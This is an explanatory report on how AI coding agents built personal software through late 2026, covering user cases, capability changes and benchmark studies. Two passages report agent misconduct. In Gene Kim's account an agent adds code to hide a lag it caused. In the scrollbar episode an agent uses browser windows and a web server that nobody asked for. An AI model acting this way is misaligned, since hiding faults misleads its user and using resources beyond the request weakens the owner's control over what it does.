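Other programs do one small chore and need no attention. A month before the fasting timer, Paterson made a script in Python, a language he had never used. It runs on his computer every night and files or deletes email by sender after two weeks. In March 2026 Willison vibe-coded two monitors for his Mac's menu bar, one for network traffic and one for the graphics processor, and he was still using both every day in August. Craig Mod, a writer who calls himself an OK-but-not-great coder, has tools that convert currencies and add copied text to a running file. Mod writes in *Software Bonkers*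 (2026) that he uses such tools several times a day, though it is unknown whether he has read their code.

### What the cases have in common

| Program | Builder's programming skill | Tool or model, and date | Time and cost | Did the builder read the code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swim Log, Capture | Some | Claude, by November 2026 | Not given | No |
| Beep finder | Professional | Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Not given | Unknown |
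| Tree Appreciator | Professional | Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 | One prompt, about 3 hours | No |
| Emberwick | Professional | Claude, October 2026 | Not given | No |
| Battle Drones | Professional | Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, July to October 2026 | 12 main versions | Almost none |
| Fasting timer | None | Claude Code, September 2026 | About 8 hours, within an £18 monthly subscription | Not mentioned |
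| Task manager | None | Lovable, spring 2025 | In use by the third day, free | Not mentioned |
| Wargame | None | ChatGPT, 2026 | 20 to 25 hours | Unknown, but edited none |
| Household app | Not stated | Claude, 2026 | Usable in about a month | Unknown |

In most of these cases the builder is also the main user. Scheinfeldt thinks this is why the method suited his recent projects better than AcadiMeet. His own preferences were enough for Swim Log, but AcadiMeet was for academics, and he answered Claude's good questions about them from his own preferences instead of listening to the academics.

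The builder can usually tell by using the program whether it works, and little harm is done if it doesn't. A dull game wastes an evening, and a beep finder that points to the wrong pile of boxes means some extra digging. The fasting timer comes closest to an exception, because a doctor reads its figures and an error of an hour is easy to overlook. It is also the program that the builder and his agents worked hardest to check.

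Nearly all these programs were new, too, so the agent didn't have to understand and preserve years of earlier work. Gene Kim, an author and former chief technology officer, had a harder job in March 2025. He wanted to revive a 13,000-line tool he had written for himself to sort notes and to-do items. He had barely touched it for two years and no longer remembered it well. In an account for IT Revolution (2025), he says that he got it working again with Claude Code in six or seven hours over two days, for $80, and also fixed a bug that had annoyed him for four years.

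Kim read the changes as they came and stopped the agent several times. At one point it treated a list as corrupted and began reloading it from the server, which made typing lag by three to five seconds. It then added more code to hide the delay, until Kim threw the changes away. Anyone would have noticed the lag, but Kim found only by opening a file that Claude had wrapped his code in six or seven layers of error handling. The program still worked, so someone who never read the code would have kept adding to it. The model was much older than those in most of the other cases, so a current one might have done better.

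### Abandoned and failed projects

People seldom write about a program they gave up on after an evening. Those who write about their programs tend to have a blog and an interest in the subject, and they usually publish soon after finishing, while they are still pleased with the result. So these cases can't show how many attempts fail, or how many programs people still use a year later. Among the programs whose makers deliberately left the code unread, the longest recorded use is about five months, for Willison's menu-bar monitors.

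People mostly report failures as part of a success story, as with Grush's Android app. Dwyer (2025) is unusually open about them in *Claude Code Is All You Need*. In mid-2025 Dwyer, an experienced programmer, wrote a description of about 500 words for an app that splits expenses among friends and gave it to Claude Code. The result was a single file of 900 lines, and it worked in the few cases he tried.

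He also gave the agent the description without its last five lines, which had told it to use one file, keep to simple tools and make the design clean. The agent produced 15 files that relied on 500 megabytes of other people's code, and users couldn't register. The working version benefited from his earlier attempts, and he reports only one result from each description, so luck may explain part of the difference. Someone who doesn't program probably wouldn't have known to write most of those five lines.

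In July 2025 Dwyer also gave Claude Code a rented server and told it to build a startup with as little help from him as possible. It chose server monitoring and put a complete website online. The site described a service for monitoring customers' servers, but it could monitor only the server it ran on. He advertised it on Hacker News and Reddit, where everyone ignored it. After about 100 sets of changes, he switched the agent off to save his usage allowance for something more useful.

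Some people stop altogether. In an April 2026 post that he later deleted, the journalist Matthew Yglesias wrote that after five months he had decided he didn't want to vibe code and would rather buy software from professional companies.

A newer model can also improve a program that its owner had abandoned. In January 2026 Willison vibe-coded an engine, written entirely in Python, for running WebAssembly, a compact format for programs that usually run in browsers. He then left it alone for months, until Opus 5.5 came out in September and he asked it to assess the project and work out how to improve it. With little further prompting, Opus made 42 sets of changes, and the engine now handles almost the whole WebAssembly specification. Willison still says he wouldn't trust the engine at all.

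## What changed between early 2025 and late 2026, and why?

In early 2025 coding agents could make small, familiar programs, and their users had to correct them often. By November 2026 Willison could get a program built just by describing it clearly. People who use agents every day tend to describe the change as a few sudden jumps, but measurements suggest steadier improvement. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the models rather than the harnesses around them.

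### Early 2025: small programs and frequent correction

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote in December 2025 that a year earlier Claude had struggled with the punctuation of shell commands and had worked "for seconds or minutes at a time" (quoted in Willison, 2025). For most of 2025, Willison didn't use Claude Code as his everyday tool, because he had to correct it so often that it didn't clearly save him time.

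Models did best with programs that many people had already written. In August 2025, *Vibe Coding Experiment Failures*, from the programming-education site Invent with Python (2025), listed small programs that models had failed to make. When asked for pinball, a model made Pong, and when asked for a lava lamp, it drew perfect circles instead of shifting blobs. In several attempts at an abacus with beads that slide when clicked, the wrong beads moved, beads couldn't slide back, and the number at the bottom of the window was sometimes negative. The article concluded that models could make a stopwatch or a to-do list, but failed at anything slightly unusual or anything that depended on shapes and positions.

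### October 2025: nanochat

In October 2025 Karpathy released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every stage of building a small version of ChatGPT. When someone on X asked how much of it he had written by hand, he said nearly all of it, with help from autocompletion. He had tried agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found them "net unhelpful", according to a copy of the exchange on Hacker News. He suggested that nanochat might be too different from the code the models had learned from.

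Karpathy gave an example in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Nanochat trains a model on eight graphics processors, which have to keep combining their results. Most programmers use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own, and the coding models kept suggesting the standard one. They also added error handling he didn't need and called outdated functions.

Agents did help him with a routine report and with a faster version, in the Rust language, of the program that splits text into tokens. He was fairly new to Rust, but he already had a Python version that he fully understood and tests to check the new one against. So even then, he could leave a job to an agent if the code was of a common kind and he had a good way to check it.

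The interview is better known for Karpathy's remark that agents "just don't work". Willison (2025) pointed out that Karpathy was talking about agents that could replace an employee or intern. Willison thought coding agents that run tools in a loop had already arrived.

### November 2025: everyday programming

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Opus 4.5 was the first model Willison had used in Claude Code that generally did the right thing without correction. The GPT-5.1 models improved Codex in a similar way. Willison could now leave most of his everyday programming problems to an agent and get them solved faster than he could himself.

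Fowler's *November Inflection* (2026) also picks November 2025 and names GPT-5.2 alongside Opus 4.5, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated 11 December. The mistake probably came from Willison, since Fowler quotes a January post in which Willison (2026) also put GPT-5.2 in November. By September, Willison named GPT-5.1 instead (*2026 in LLMs (so far)*, 2026).

Karpathy also switched to working mostly with agents. He did about 80% of his programming by hand in November and about 80% with agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In February he wrote that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes his example, a dashboard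 for analyzing video. He typed the task in plain English, and the agent worked for 30 minutes, solving problems on its own. He said the same task would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

People with less programming skill also noticed a difference. Deni Ellis Béchard had tried the app builder Replit and the editor Windsurf, but often got stuck on problems that a better programmer could have solved. He reports in Scientific American's *Software is becoming something you speak into existence* that he made several websites with Claude Code in early 2026. Whenever something went wrong, he described the problem and the agent fixed it.

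The agents still had limits. Karpathy warned in January that they made "subtle conceptual errors", built on wrong assumptions without asking, and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. According to gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take* (2026), he found in February that agents couldn't carry out an open-ended request to make nanochat better, though he called them "incredibly net useful" for well-defined tasks. Osmani, in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, suspects that Karpathy's reversal applies more to new and personal projects than to old code.

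Some of the early excitement also wore off. Over the holidays, Willison vibe-coded a version of JavaScript that runs inside Python, which he later called "buggy, slow, insecure" and half-baked. He says in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) that he has quietly retired quite a few other projects from those weeks. Some agents also still performed poorly. In December, Ars Technica asked four of them to build a Minesweeper game, according to Tom's Hardware's *Turns out AI can actually build competent Minesweeper clones*. Codex did best, while Google's Gemini CLI made a game with buttons but no tiles.

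### June and July 2026: a goal and some tools

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, Willison (2026) found it slow and expensive, but after five and a half hours he was struggling to find a task it couldn't do. Users lost access three days after the release because of US export controls, and the model didn't return until 1 July.

*Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) shows what was new. One of Willison's programs had an unwanted scrollbar. He gave Claude Code a screenshot, asked it to look for the cause in the packages the program used, and left the room.

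Fable started a copy of the program and opened it in several browsers, but couldn't reproduce the fault. It worked out that Willison normally used Safari. It had no ready-made way to take screenshots of Safari, so it wrote a script that found the right window and captured it. The scrollbar was in a box that opened only when the user pressed a key, so Fable changed the page to simulate the key press 1.2 seconds after loading. It also built a small web server to receive measurements from the page. Then one of Anthropic's safety filters switched the session to the older Opus 4.8, which used the same methods to find the fault and test a fix.

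The fix was two lines long, and the session would have cost about $12 at full price. A programmer who knew where to look might have made the change in a minute, but Willison didn't need to know where to look or how to test it. He now calls models "Fable class" if they can solve a problem by brute force when given a goal and the necessary tools. But the agent also used browser windows and a web server he hadn't asked for, and the episode convinced him that he needed to restrict what it could access.

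By 24 July 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, which it described as close to Fable 5 at half the price (Willison, 2026).

### September to November 2026: 3D models, games and "Fable can build it"

Models then got better at work that a user judges by eye. Willison first noticed good 3D modeling in Fable 5, and it improved greatly with Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 models. They can now produce credible 3D models of almost anything he asks for. A year earlier, Invent with Python had listed work with shapes and positions as something models couldn't do. Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, was also the first model that seemed to Willison to understand fun, as with Battle Drones.

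In November he went further, writing that if you can imagine and clearly describe a piece of software, "Fable can build it". He called this a wild thing to say, but it matched his experience with Fable 5.2, which had helped him publish eight new versions of his own software in three weeks. He hadn't decided whether that model was another turning point or an ordinary improvement.

"Clearly describe" is an important condition. On 15 November Willison (2026) published an add-on for showing data on maps, most of it built from a single prompt to Fable 5.2. In the prompt, he told the model to study two existing add-ons and a demonstration page, then combine the add-ons' features using two named mapping tools. Someone who didn't know those projects couldn't have written that prompt. In an interview for *Lenny's Podcast* recorded the next day, Willison (2026) said that his engineering skills let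 him work so fast with agents. He had trouble imagining a non-specialist making software that was good for other people to use, rather than just for personal use.

### Were the jumps sudden?

Willison's first reaction to Opus 4.5 was much more cautious than his later account. Anthropic gave him access over the weekend before its release, and in two days he added 2,022 lines to one of his programs and deleted 1,173, with the model doing most of the work. His access ended on Sunday before he had finished, so he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, concluded that his tasks hadn't revealed a meaningful difference between the two models.

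This is awkward for anyone who thinks the November models were a clean break. He may simply have had easy work left by Sunday evening. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also saw no break that month. It measured how long a programming job GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could finish, and METR called the result an "on-trend improvement" over GPT-5. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication.)

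Steady improvement can feel sudden. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, and any uncorrected mistake spoils the result. If each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*²⁰, which is 36% when *p* is 95%, 82% when it is 99%, and 96% when it is 99.8%.

Whether to use the agent depends on what failure costs. Say the job takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand. Writing the request and checking the result takes 15 minutes, and when the agent fails, finding and repairing the fault takes another 90. The expected time with the agent is then

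15 + 90(1 − *p*²⁰) minutes

| Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that 20 in a row succeed | Expected time with the agent | Chance that 100 in a row succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 73 minutes | 0.6% |
| 96% | 44% | 65 minutes | 2% |
| 97% | 54% | 56 minutes | 5% |
| 99% | 82% | 31 minutes | 37% |
| 99.8% | 96% | 19 minutes | 82% |

These times are invented, but they show how a small improvement can change someone's habits. Going from 96% to 97% cuts the expected time by only nine minutes, but that brings it below the hour the job takes by hand. A sensible programmer would therefore give the job to the 97% model but do it by hand if only the 96% model were available. Willison similarly says that an incremental improvement sometimes crosses "an invisible line".

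The last column suggests why there could be several such moments. At 99% per step, an agent is good at 20-step jobs but fails most 100-step jobs, so users who have just started to trust it with short jobs will reach another threshold later with long ones. Real steps aren't independent, and a good agent notices many of its own mistakes, so *p* is the chance that a step goes right or that the agent repairs it in time.

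The trade-off is different for people who can't program. They can't do the job by hand in an hour, so they may be happy to get a working program even after several failed attempts. This could be why Masnick already found Lovable useful in the spring of 2025, when Willison was still correcting Claude Code.

Free time also mattered. Fowler notes that the Christmas break gave busy people a couple of weeks to try the new models. Many of them discovered several months of progress at once. Karpathy dates the change to December and Willison to November, which may partly reflect when each had time to experiment.

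Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that AI progress sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. So the models probably improved faster than before, but there is little evidence of a single leap in November 2025.

### The same games from successive models

The software developer Senko Rašić has been asking successive models to build the same games from a single prompt, and publishes the results in *Vibecode Benchmarks* for anyone to play. The four main games are Minesweeper, a real-time strategy game, a Minecraft-like world of blocks and a flight simulator.

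The entries from the summer of 2025, including GPT-5's, are all Minesweeper. The strategy game first appears on 5 February 2026, with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and the block world and flying simulator first appear in July. This makes the November claims harder to test, because there is no strategy game from a 2025 model to compare with the later ones. In 2026 Rašić used Minesweeper mainly for much smaller models. In April a version of Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, built Minesweeper from one prompt.

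Rašić gives the cost and time for some of the later games:

| Game | Claude Opus 5 (25 July 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | $21, 40 minutes | $14, 47 minutes |
| Block world | $19, 50 minutes | $14, 48 minutes |
| Flying simulator | $24, 90 minutes | $11, 46 minutes |
| All three | $64, 180 minutes | $39, 141 minutes |

The cost of the three games fell by 39% in two months. The comparison is fair because both models ran in Claude Code at the same effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks.

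The collection has no scores, so a cheaper game isn't necessarily as good, and each model normally gets only one attempt at each game. The rules also vary slightly. Rašić reported one bug to Sonnet 5 and let it fix it, and some of the Chinese models worked in a chat window instead of a harness on his computer. But unlike with most benchmarks, anyone can open the February strategy game beside the September one and judge the difference.

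### Training on results that a computer can check

The improvement probably came mainly from a change in how companies train the models. Learning to continue existing text and code teaches a model what programs usually look like, but not whether a particular program works.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a test suite passes. Programming suits this well because a computer can run millions of such checks without a person reading anything.

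Suppose a model tries to fix the same bug eight times and passes the tests twice. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each score, so the two successes count as +0.75 and the six failures as −0.25. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. The training tasks therefore have to get harder as the model improves.

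An agent trained this way also practices running the tests, reading the error and trying again. Training should reinforce these habits because they lead to a pass more often than stopping early does. Karpathy named "tenacity" among the things that had improved by February 2026.

Willison credits the November models to this method. He says OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 using it to improve the code their models wrote, especially inside Codex and Claude Code. Epoch AI's results fit his account. It found a speed-up in subjects where a computer can check the answer, but none on WeirdML V2, a test that gives the model no external tools, which is a setup that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. Epoch AI warns that it has only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could have missed a change. The companies may also have put more effort of every kind into programming,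 which would produce the same pattern. *METR time horizons*, an early-2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, also links the faster progress to growing spending on reinforcement learning.

The enjoyable games are harder to explain this way, since no test suite can check whether a game is fun. Willison doesn't know why 3D modeling improved either. Robots need a good sense of space, and he wonders whether the companies were working on robotics and improved 3D modeling as a side effect, or the reverse.

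### Memory, vision and computation

A longer context window helps an agent keep track of a large program, but it can't explain Opus 4.5's improvement, because that model had the same 200,000-token window as Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, to keep working through repeated compaction, over millions of tokens in a single task. Fable 5 had a million-token window, five times as large as Opus 4.5's, according to spokes-wiki's *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5 (Simon Willison)*.

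Better image understanding probably matters more for games and page layouts. Fable could work on the scrollbar because it could see the fault in Willison's screenshot and then compare its own screenshots. *RIFT* (2026) tests a closely related ability by having agents rebuild interactive 3D worlds in code. Its experiments with different harnesses suggest that success comes more from perception and error correction than from the harness.

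Models also do more computation per task. Most harnesses now have an effort setting, and OpenAI designed GPT-5.1 to think briefly about easy tasks and keep exploring difficult ones. Price cuts helped make this affordable. Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, a third of the price of the previous Opus, so people could use Anthropic's strongest model for ordinary work. This may be part of why November felt like a turning point.

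More computation doesn't help if the model can't use it well. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the preliminary result. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the typical successful one. The extra tokens didn't prevent those failures, though they probably didn't cause them, since harder tasks take longer and fail more often.

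### Model or harness?

Claude Code had already been out for nine months when Opus 4.5 was released, so the harness alone can't explain why Willison suddenly found it reliable. Experiments that change one part at a time lead to the same conclusion.

METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple harness of its own, little more than the basic loop. It then resampled the results many times to see how much depended on luck. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of these samples. GPT-5 in Codex beat another of METR's harnesses in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, the agents worked without a user, and METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively. The test didn't measure how well a harness helps someone approve a plan or undo a mistake.

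*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) uses the results of many agents on two public leaderboards ("scaffold" is another word for harness). Where the same models appeared in several harnesses, the model accounted for 81% to 91% of the variation in ability and the harness for 5% to 14%. The remaining 4% to 5% came from particular combinations that did better or worse than the model and harness would separately predict.

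*SWE-Bench Pro V2* made a similar comparison, running three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. Its figures are much smaller, but unlike the earlier ones, they measure how much each factor explains why one run succeeded and another failed. Task difficulty explained 32% of this variation, the model 2.7%, and the harness 0.3%, so the model still explained nine times as much as the harness.

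The harness affects token use more. In the same experiment, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task across three harnesses and two models, while success rates in matched comparisons differed by at most eight percentage points. It links the extra tokens to turns in which the agent neither edited a file nor ran a new command.

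All these studies compare harnesses that existed at about the same time, so they can't show how much Claude Code itself improved between February 2025 and November 2026. To find out, someone would have to run one model in old and new versions of the same harness. *Model or Scaffold?* notes that the names on leaderboards often omit the harness version and the number of attempts allowed.

The companies know more about the causes but publish little of it. When Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model, it usually gives prices, limits and benchmark scores, but not which training tasks it used or how much each change contributed. Each company also tunes its models and harnesses to work together. If a model learns during training to use Claude Code's tools well, the improvement comes from both the model and the harness, and even complete figures might not fully separate their contributions.

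## How often does an app built from a written description work?

In March 2026, the best of 16 models built web apps in which an average of 62% of the tested features worked. By November, the best score on the same test was 94%. The test, Vibe Code Bench, is a set of 100 app descriptions from the testing company Vals AI. It counts failures as well as successes, which people seldom do when describing their own projects. An app with 94% of its features working is still partly broken, so the share of apps with no faults is probably lower than either score suggests.

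### How Vibe Code Bench works

Each task in *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) is a nontechnical description of a web app, less than a page long. Of the 100 apps, 24 are for personal use, such as a habit tracker; 45 are apps that someone starting a business might build, such as one for reserving parking spaces; and 31 are internal company tools, such as one for approving purchases. GPT-5 drafted the descriptions and product managers edited them. Twenty-eight of the apps have to send email, take payments or both.

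The model works alone for up to five hours in a modified version of OpenHands, an open-source harness. It has a shell, a browser, a database, and test versions of an email service and a payment service. It can't ask the user anything, and nobody reports faults to it afterwards. This makes the test harder than ordinary vibe coding, in which Willison could tell Codex to fix the raccoons' eyeballs. But the test is also easier in one way, because the description comes with several pages of technical instructions that a beginner wouldn't know how to write. They name the tools to use, warn about common mistakes and include an order in capital letters to test the app before submitting it.

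A second agent then opens the finished app in a browser and uses it as a person would, without looking at the code. It follows between 6 and 23 workflows per app, 964 in all. A workflow is a sequence of user actions that the app must support, such as creating an account, posting a message, commenting on it and signing out. Workflows average about ten substeps, and a workflow passes if at least 90% of its substeps succeed. The app's score is the percentage of its workflows that pass, and the model's score is the average over all its apps. If an app doesn't start, all its workflows fail.

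Take an invented app for keeping track of books lent to friends:

| Workflow | Substeps that succeed | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a book | 8 of 8 | 100% | Pass |
| Lend a book | 10 of 10 | 100% | Pass |
| Mark a book as returned | 11 of 11 | 100% | Pass |
| Search for a book | 9 of 10 | 90% | Pass |
| List overdue books | 10 of 12 | 83% | Fail |
| Delete a book | 8 of 9 | 89% | Fail |

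The app scores 67% because four of its six workflows pass, although 56 of its 60 substeps succeeded. Under the pass rule, searching passes with one failed substep out of ten, but deleting fails with one out of nine. The rule also gives every substep equal weight. Tran and colleagues meant it to allow minor errors, but searching would pass even if the one failure was that the book didn't appear in the results.

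### The first results

Vals AI first released the benchmark in November 2025, according to Krishnan (2025), in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*. It revised the test in February 2026 and ran every model again. The results that Tran and colleagues published in March cover 50 of the 100 apps, because Vals AI keeps the other half for validation. These are six of the 16 models:

| Model | Score | Cost per app | Time per app |
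|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 61.8% | $11.91 | 76 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.6% | $8.69 | 21 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5% | $17.75 | 83 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.0% | $3.83 | 20 minutes |
| GLM-5 | 23.4% | $40.27 | 224 minutes |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.2% | $0.21 | 9 minutes |

With only 50 apps, the top scores each have a standard error of four to five percentage points, so GPT-5.3-Codex's lead over Opus 4.6 may be luck. GLM-5 is much too far behind them for luck to explain the gap. It was the best of the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but also the slowest and most expensive model in the test.

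GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77% on the personal apps, 63% on the founders' apps and 49% on the company tools. The averages across all 16 models were 43%, 30% and 19%. The personal-app scores are encouraging for people who make software for themselves, but the tested half contains only 12 personal apps, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse on those than on the founders' apps. Outside services made a bigger difference than the type of app. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% on apps that needed neither email nor payments and 30% on the seven that needed both.

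Tran and colleagues also classified the failures in apps that had started successfully. In 47% of the failed workflows, a feature from the description was missing. In 20%, the fault was in signing up, logging in or getting the right kind of account. In 15%, the app blocked something it should have allowed. Most users would notice these faults and could describe them to the agent. Wrong data accounted for only 2%, but the grader checks only what is on the screen, so it could easily miss a believable wrong number like the ones that worried Paterson.

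### The leaderboard in late 2026

Newer models have taken the same test, and Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* leaderboard of 11 November 2026 lists 129 combinations of model and harness. All the scores below come from OpenHands:

| Model | Released | Score | Cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 22.6% | $6.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 20.6% | $32.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 53.5% | $17.75 |
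| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 57.6% | $8.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 71.0% | $21.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 82.7% | $26.88 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 90.4% | $41.71 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 89.6% | $38.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 90.3% | $35.77 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | $22.13 |

The November 2025 models, which Willison and Fowler remember as the turning point, don't stand out on this benchmark. Opus 4.5 scored slightly lower than Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5.1 scored 24.6%, only a little better than GPT-5. The big jump in scores came with GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. One explanation is that the benchmark requires a model to build a whole app in one go, without human intervention, while Willison was giving Opus 4.5 shorter everyday jobs.

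Cheaper models have nearly caught up with the leading model. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 87.7% at 58 cents per app, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 85.0% at about $10. In March the best open-weight model was 38 points behind the leader, and by November Kimi K3 was nine points behind.

Most people use Claude Code or Codex rather than OpenHands, and the few results for those harnesses are mostly lower. Opus 4.8 scored 77.5% in Claude Code, five points less than in OpenHands, but took 19 minutes instead of 76 and cost $6.86 instead of $26.88. GPT-5.5 scored 58.2% in Codex and 69.9% in OpenHands, where it also cost much more. These gaps are larger than most harness comparisons in other studies would suggest, and may be due more to how long each setup let the model work than to the harness itself.

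Some of the progress since March could come from exposure to the test. Tran and colleagues published the apps that the first 16 models built, along with full records of how they built them. Companies may have trained later models on this material, even without meaning to.

### How many apps have no faults?

A score on Vibe Code Bench is the average share of workflows that pass, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, warns against reading it as the share of apps that are fully correct. The 50 tested apps have 473 workflows between them, or about 9.5 each. If every workflow passed independently with probability *p*, the chance that a whole app passed would be about *p*⁹·⁵:

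| Score | Share of apps that pass every workflow, if failures are independent |
|---|---|
| 61.8% | 1% |
| 93.8% | 54% |
| 95% | 62% |

Failures aren't independent. If an app's sign-up page is broken, nearly every workflow that starts by creating an account will fail too. Some descriptions are also much harder to build from than others, so failures concentrate in a few apps.

In Tran and colleagues' study, the top five models built 250 apps, which scored about 56% on average. If each workflow had failed independently, only about one of the 250 apps would have passed every workflow, and probably none would have failed them all. Both outcomes were much more common than that, with 22 apps (8.8%) passing every workflow and 32 (12.8%) failing every one. Of GPT-5.2's 50 apps, six were perfect and nine scored zero. Tran and colleagues found that better models scored higher mainly because fewer of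 their apps scored zero.

Fable 5.2's average score of 93.8% doesn't show how many of its apps work perfectly. Suppose every app has 9.5 workflows. The score could mean that 94% of the apps are perfect and the rest don't work at all, or that only about 41% are perfect and each of the others has one failed workflow. Vals AI reports that no model consistently delivers apps that pass every test, and that even the top model still has a few with low scores, so the actual share of perfect apps is somewhere between these two figures.

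How much a fault matters depends on the user. Someone who wants a habit tracker may never use the broken feature, or may get it fixed with one more prompt. The benchmark allows no second prompt, so it probably underestimates how well the app would work for a user who keeps prompting.

### Is the grader right?

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the apps in the published results, and it makes mistakes. To measure them, Tran and colleagues had people check 18 apps by hand, covering 1,401 substeps. Two reviewers from a group of three clicked through each app without knowing which model had built it. Four models graded the same apps.

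The human reviewers agreed with each other on 88.6% to 93.6% of substeps. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with them on 86.4% on average, nearly as often as they agreed with each other, and Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well. GPT-5.2 agreed with the reviewers only 36.1% of the time, and with one of them only 31.8%. Tossing a coin would give 50%, so its errors must have been systematic. It cost 9 cents per workflow, compared with $1.48 for Sonnet 4.6, which may mean that it stopped early. GPT-5.2 came third at building apps in the main test, but a leaderboard that used it as the grader would have been unreliable.

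The grader had an error rate of 13.6%, but most of its mistakes probably occurred in broken apps, which were common among the 18 that people checked. A grader that wrongly failed 13.6% of working substeps at random would pass only about 60% of the ten-step workflows in a perfect app. Fable 5.2 scored far higher than that, so the mistakes can't be spread so evenly. The few points that separate the top models, the best of which scored 94%, could still be partly grading error.

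Scores vary more when a model rebuilds an app from the same prompt than when the same app is graded again. Tran and colleagues had three models build the same six apps five times each, and separately graded one set of apps five times. Rebuilding accounted for about 92% of the variation in scores for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about 74% for Sonnet 4.6. Someone who gets a bad first version might therefore get a better one by starting over with the same prompt.

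The grader checks only whether features work. Tran and colleagues didn't measure security, code quality or appearance. All the apps are websites built with the same tools.

### Does testing its own work help an agent?

Models that used the browser more while building tended to score higher. Across the 16 models, the correlation between browser actions per app and score was 0.72 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). It stayed at 0.72 after Tran and colleagues adjusted for how long each model worked. GPT-5.2 took 26.4 browser actions per app and scored 53.5%, while the related model GPT-5.2-Codex took 9.4 and scored 37.9%.

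Part of the correlation probably arises because agents that click through their apps find faults and fix them, but the correlation alone can't prove this. A more capable model may simply do everything better, including testing. Building a working app could also lead to more testing, because an agent has to get its app running before it can click on anything, and weaker models often got stuck on installation. With only sixteen models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.90 by the usual formula.

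Tran and colleagues tested three models on 20 apps with image input turned off, so the models could not see the pages they built. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, but Opus 4.6 was hardly affected.

*From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested the question more directly, using 20 apps from WebGen-Bench, an older set of 101 website descriptions with 647 checks. The best agents had originally failed those checks more than 70% of the time. A pass earns one point and a partial pass earns half a point. The same agent built each app with and without a tool that starts the app, runs the checks in a browser and reports what went wrong.

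Feedback from a browser can raise scores substantially. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.8% without the tool and between 83.2% and 91.5% with it, depending on how the testing was organized. It did best when it decided for itself when to test.

The tool didn't help every model. Qwen3.5 scored 75.0% without it. When Qwen3.5 both built and tested the apps, its score changed by between −4.4 and +4.8 points, and none of the changes was clearly more than chance. It often clicked on the wrong thing during testing and reported the app as broken, so it wasted its attempts repairing code that worked. When Sonnet did the testing instead, Qwen3.5's score rose to between 81.8% and 84.4%.

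A vibe coder would probably see smaller gains. Liang and colleagues let all the agents read the human-written checks that later decided their scores, but only agents with the tool could practice on them. An agent that has only a description must write its own checks, and in *TestSuiteBench* (2026) the best agent's tests caught only 55% of the faults that researchers had planted.

### Playable games and excellent games

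*WebGameBench* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on browser games, which are closer to what Willison and Rašić built. Each agent got one attempt at building each of 111 games from a detailed written description. Another agent then played the games and labeled each one excellent if it reliably met all the main requirements, usable if a player could get through it despite some faults, and unusable otherwise.

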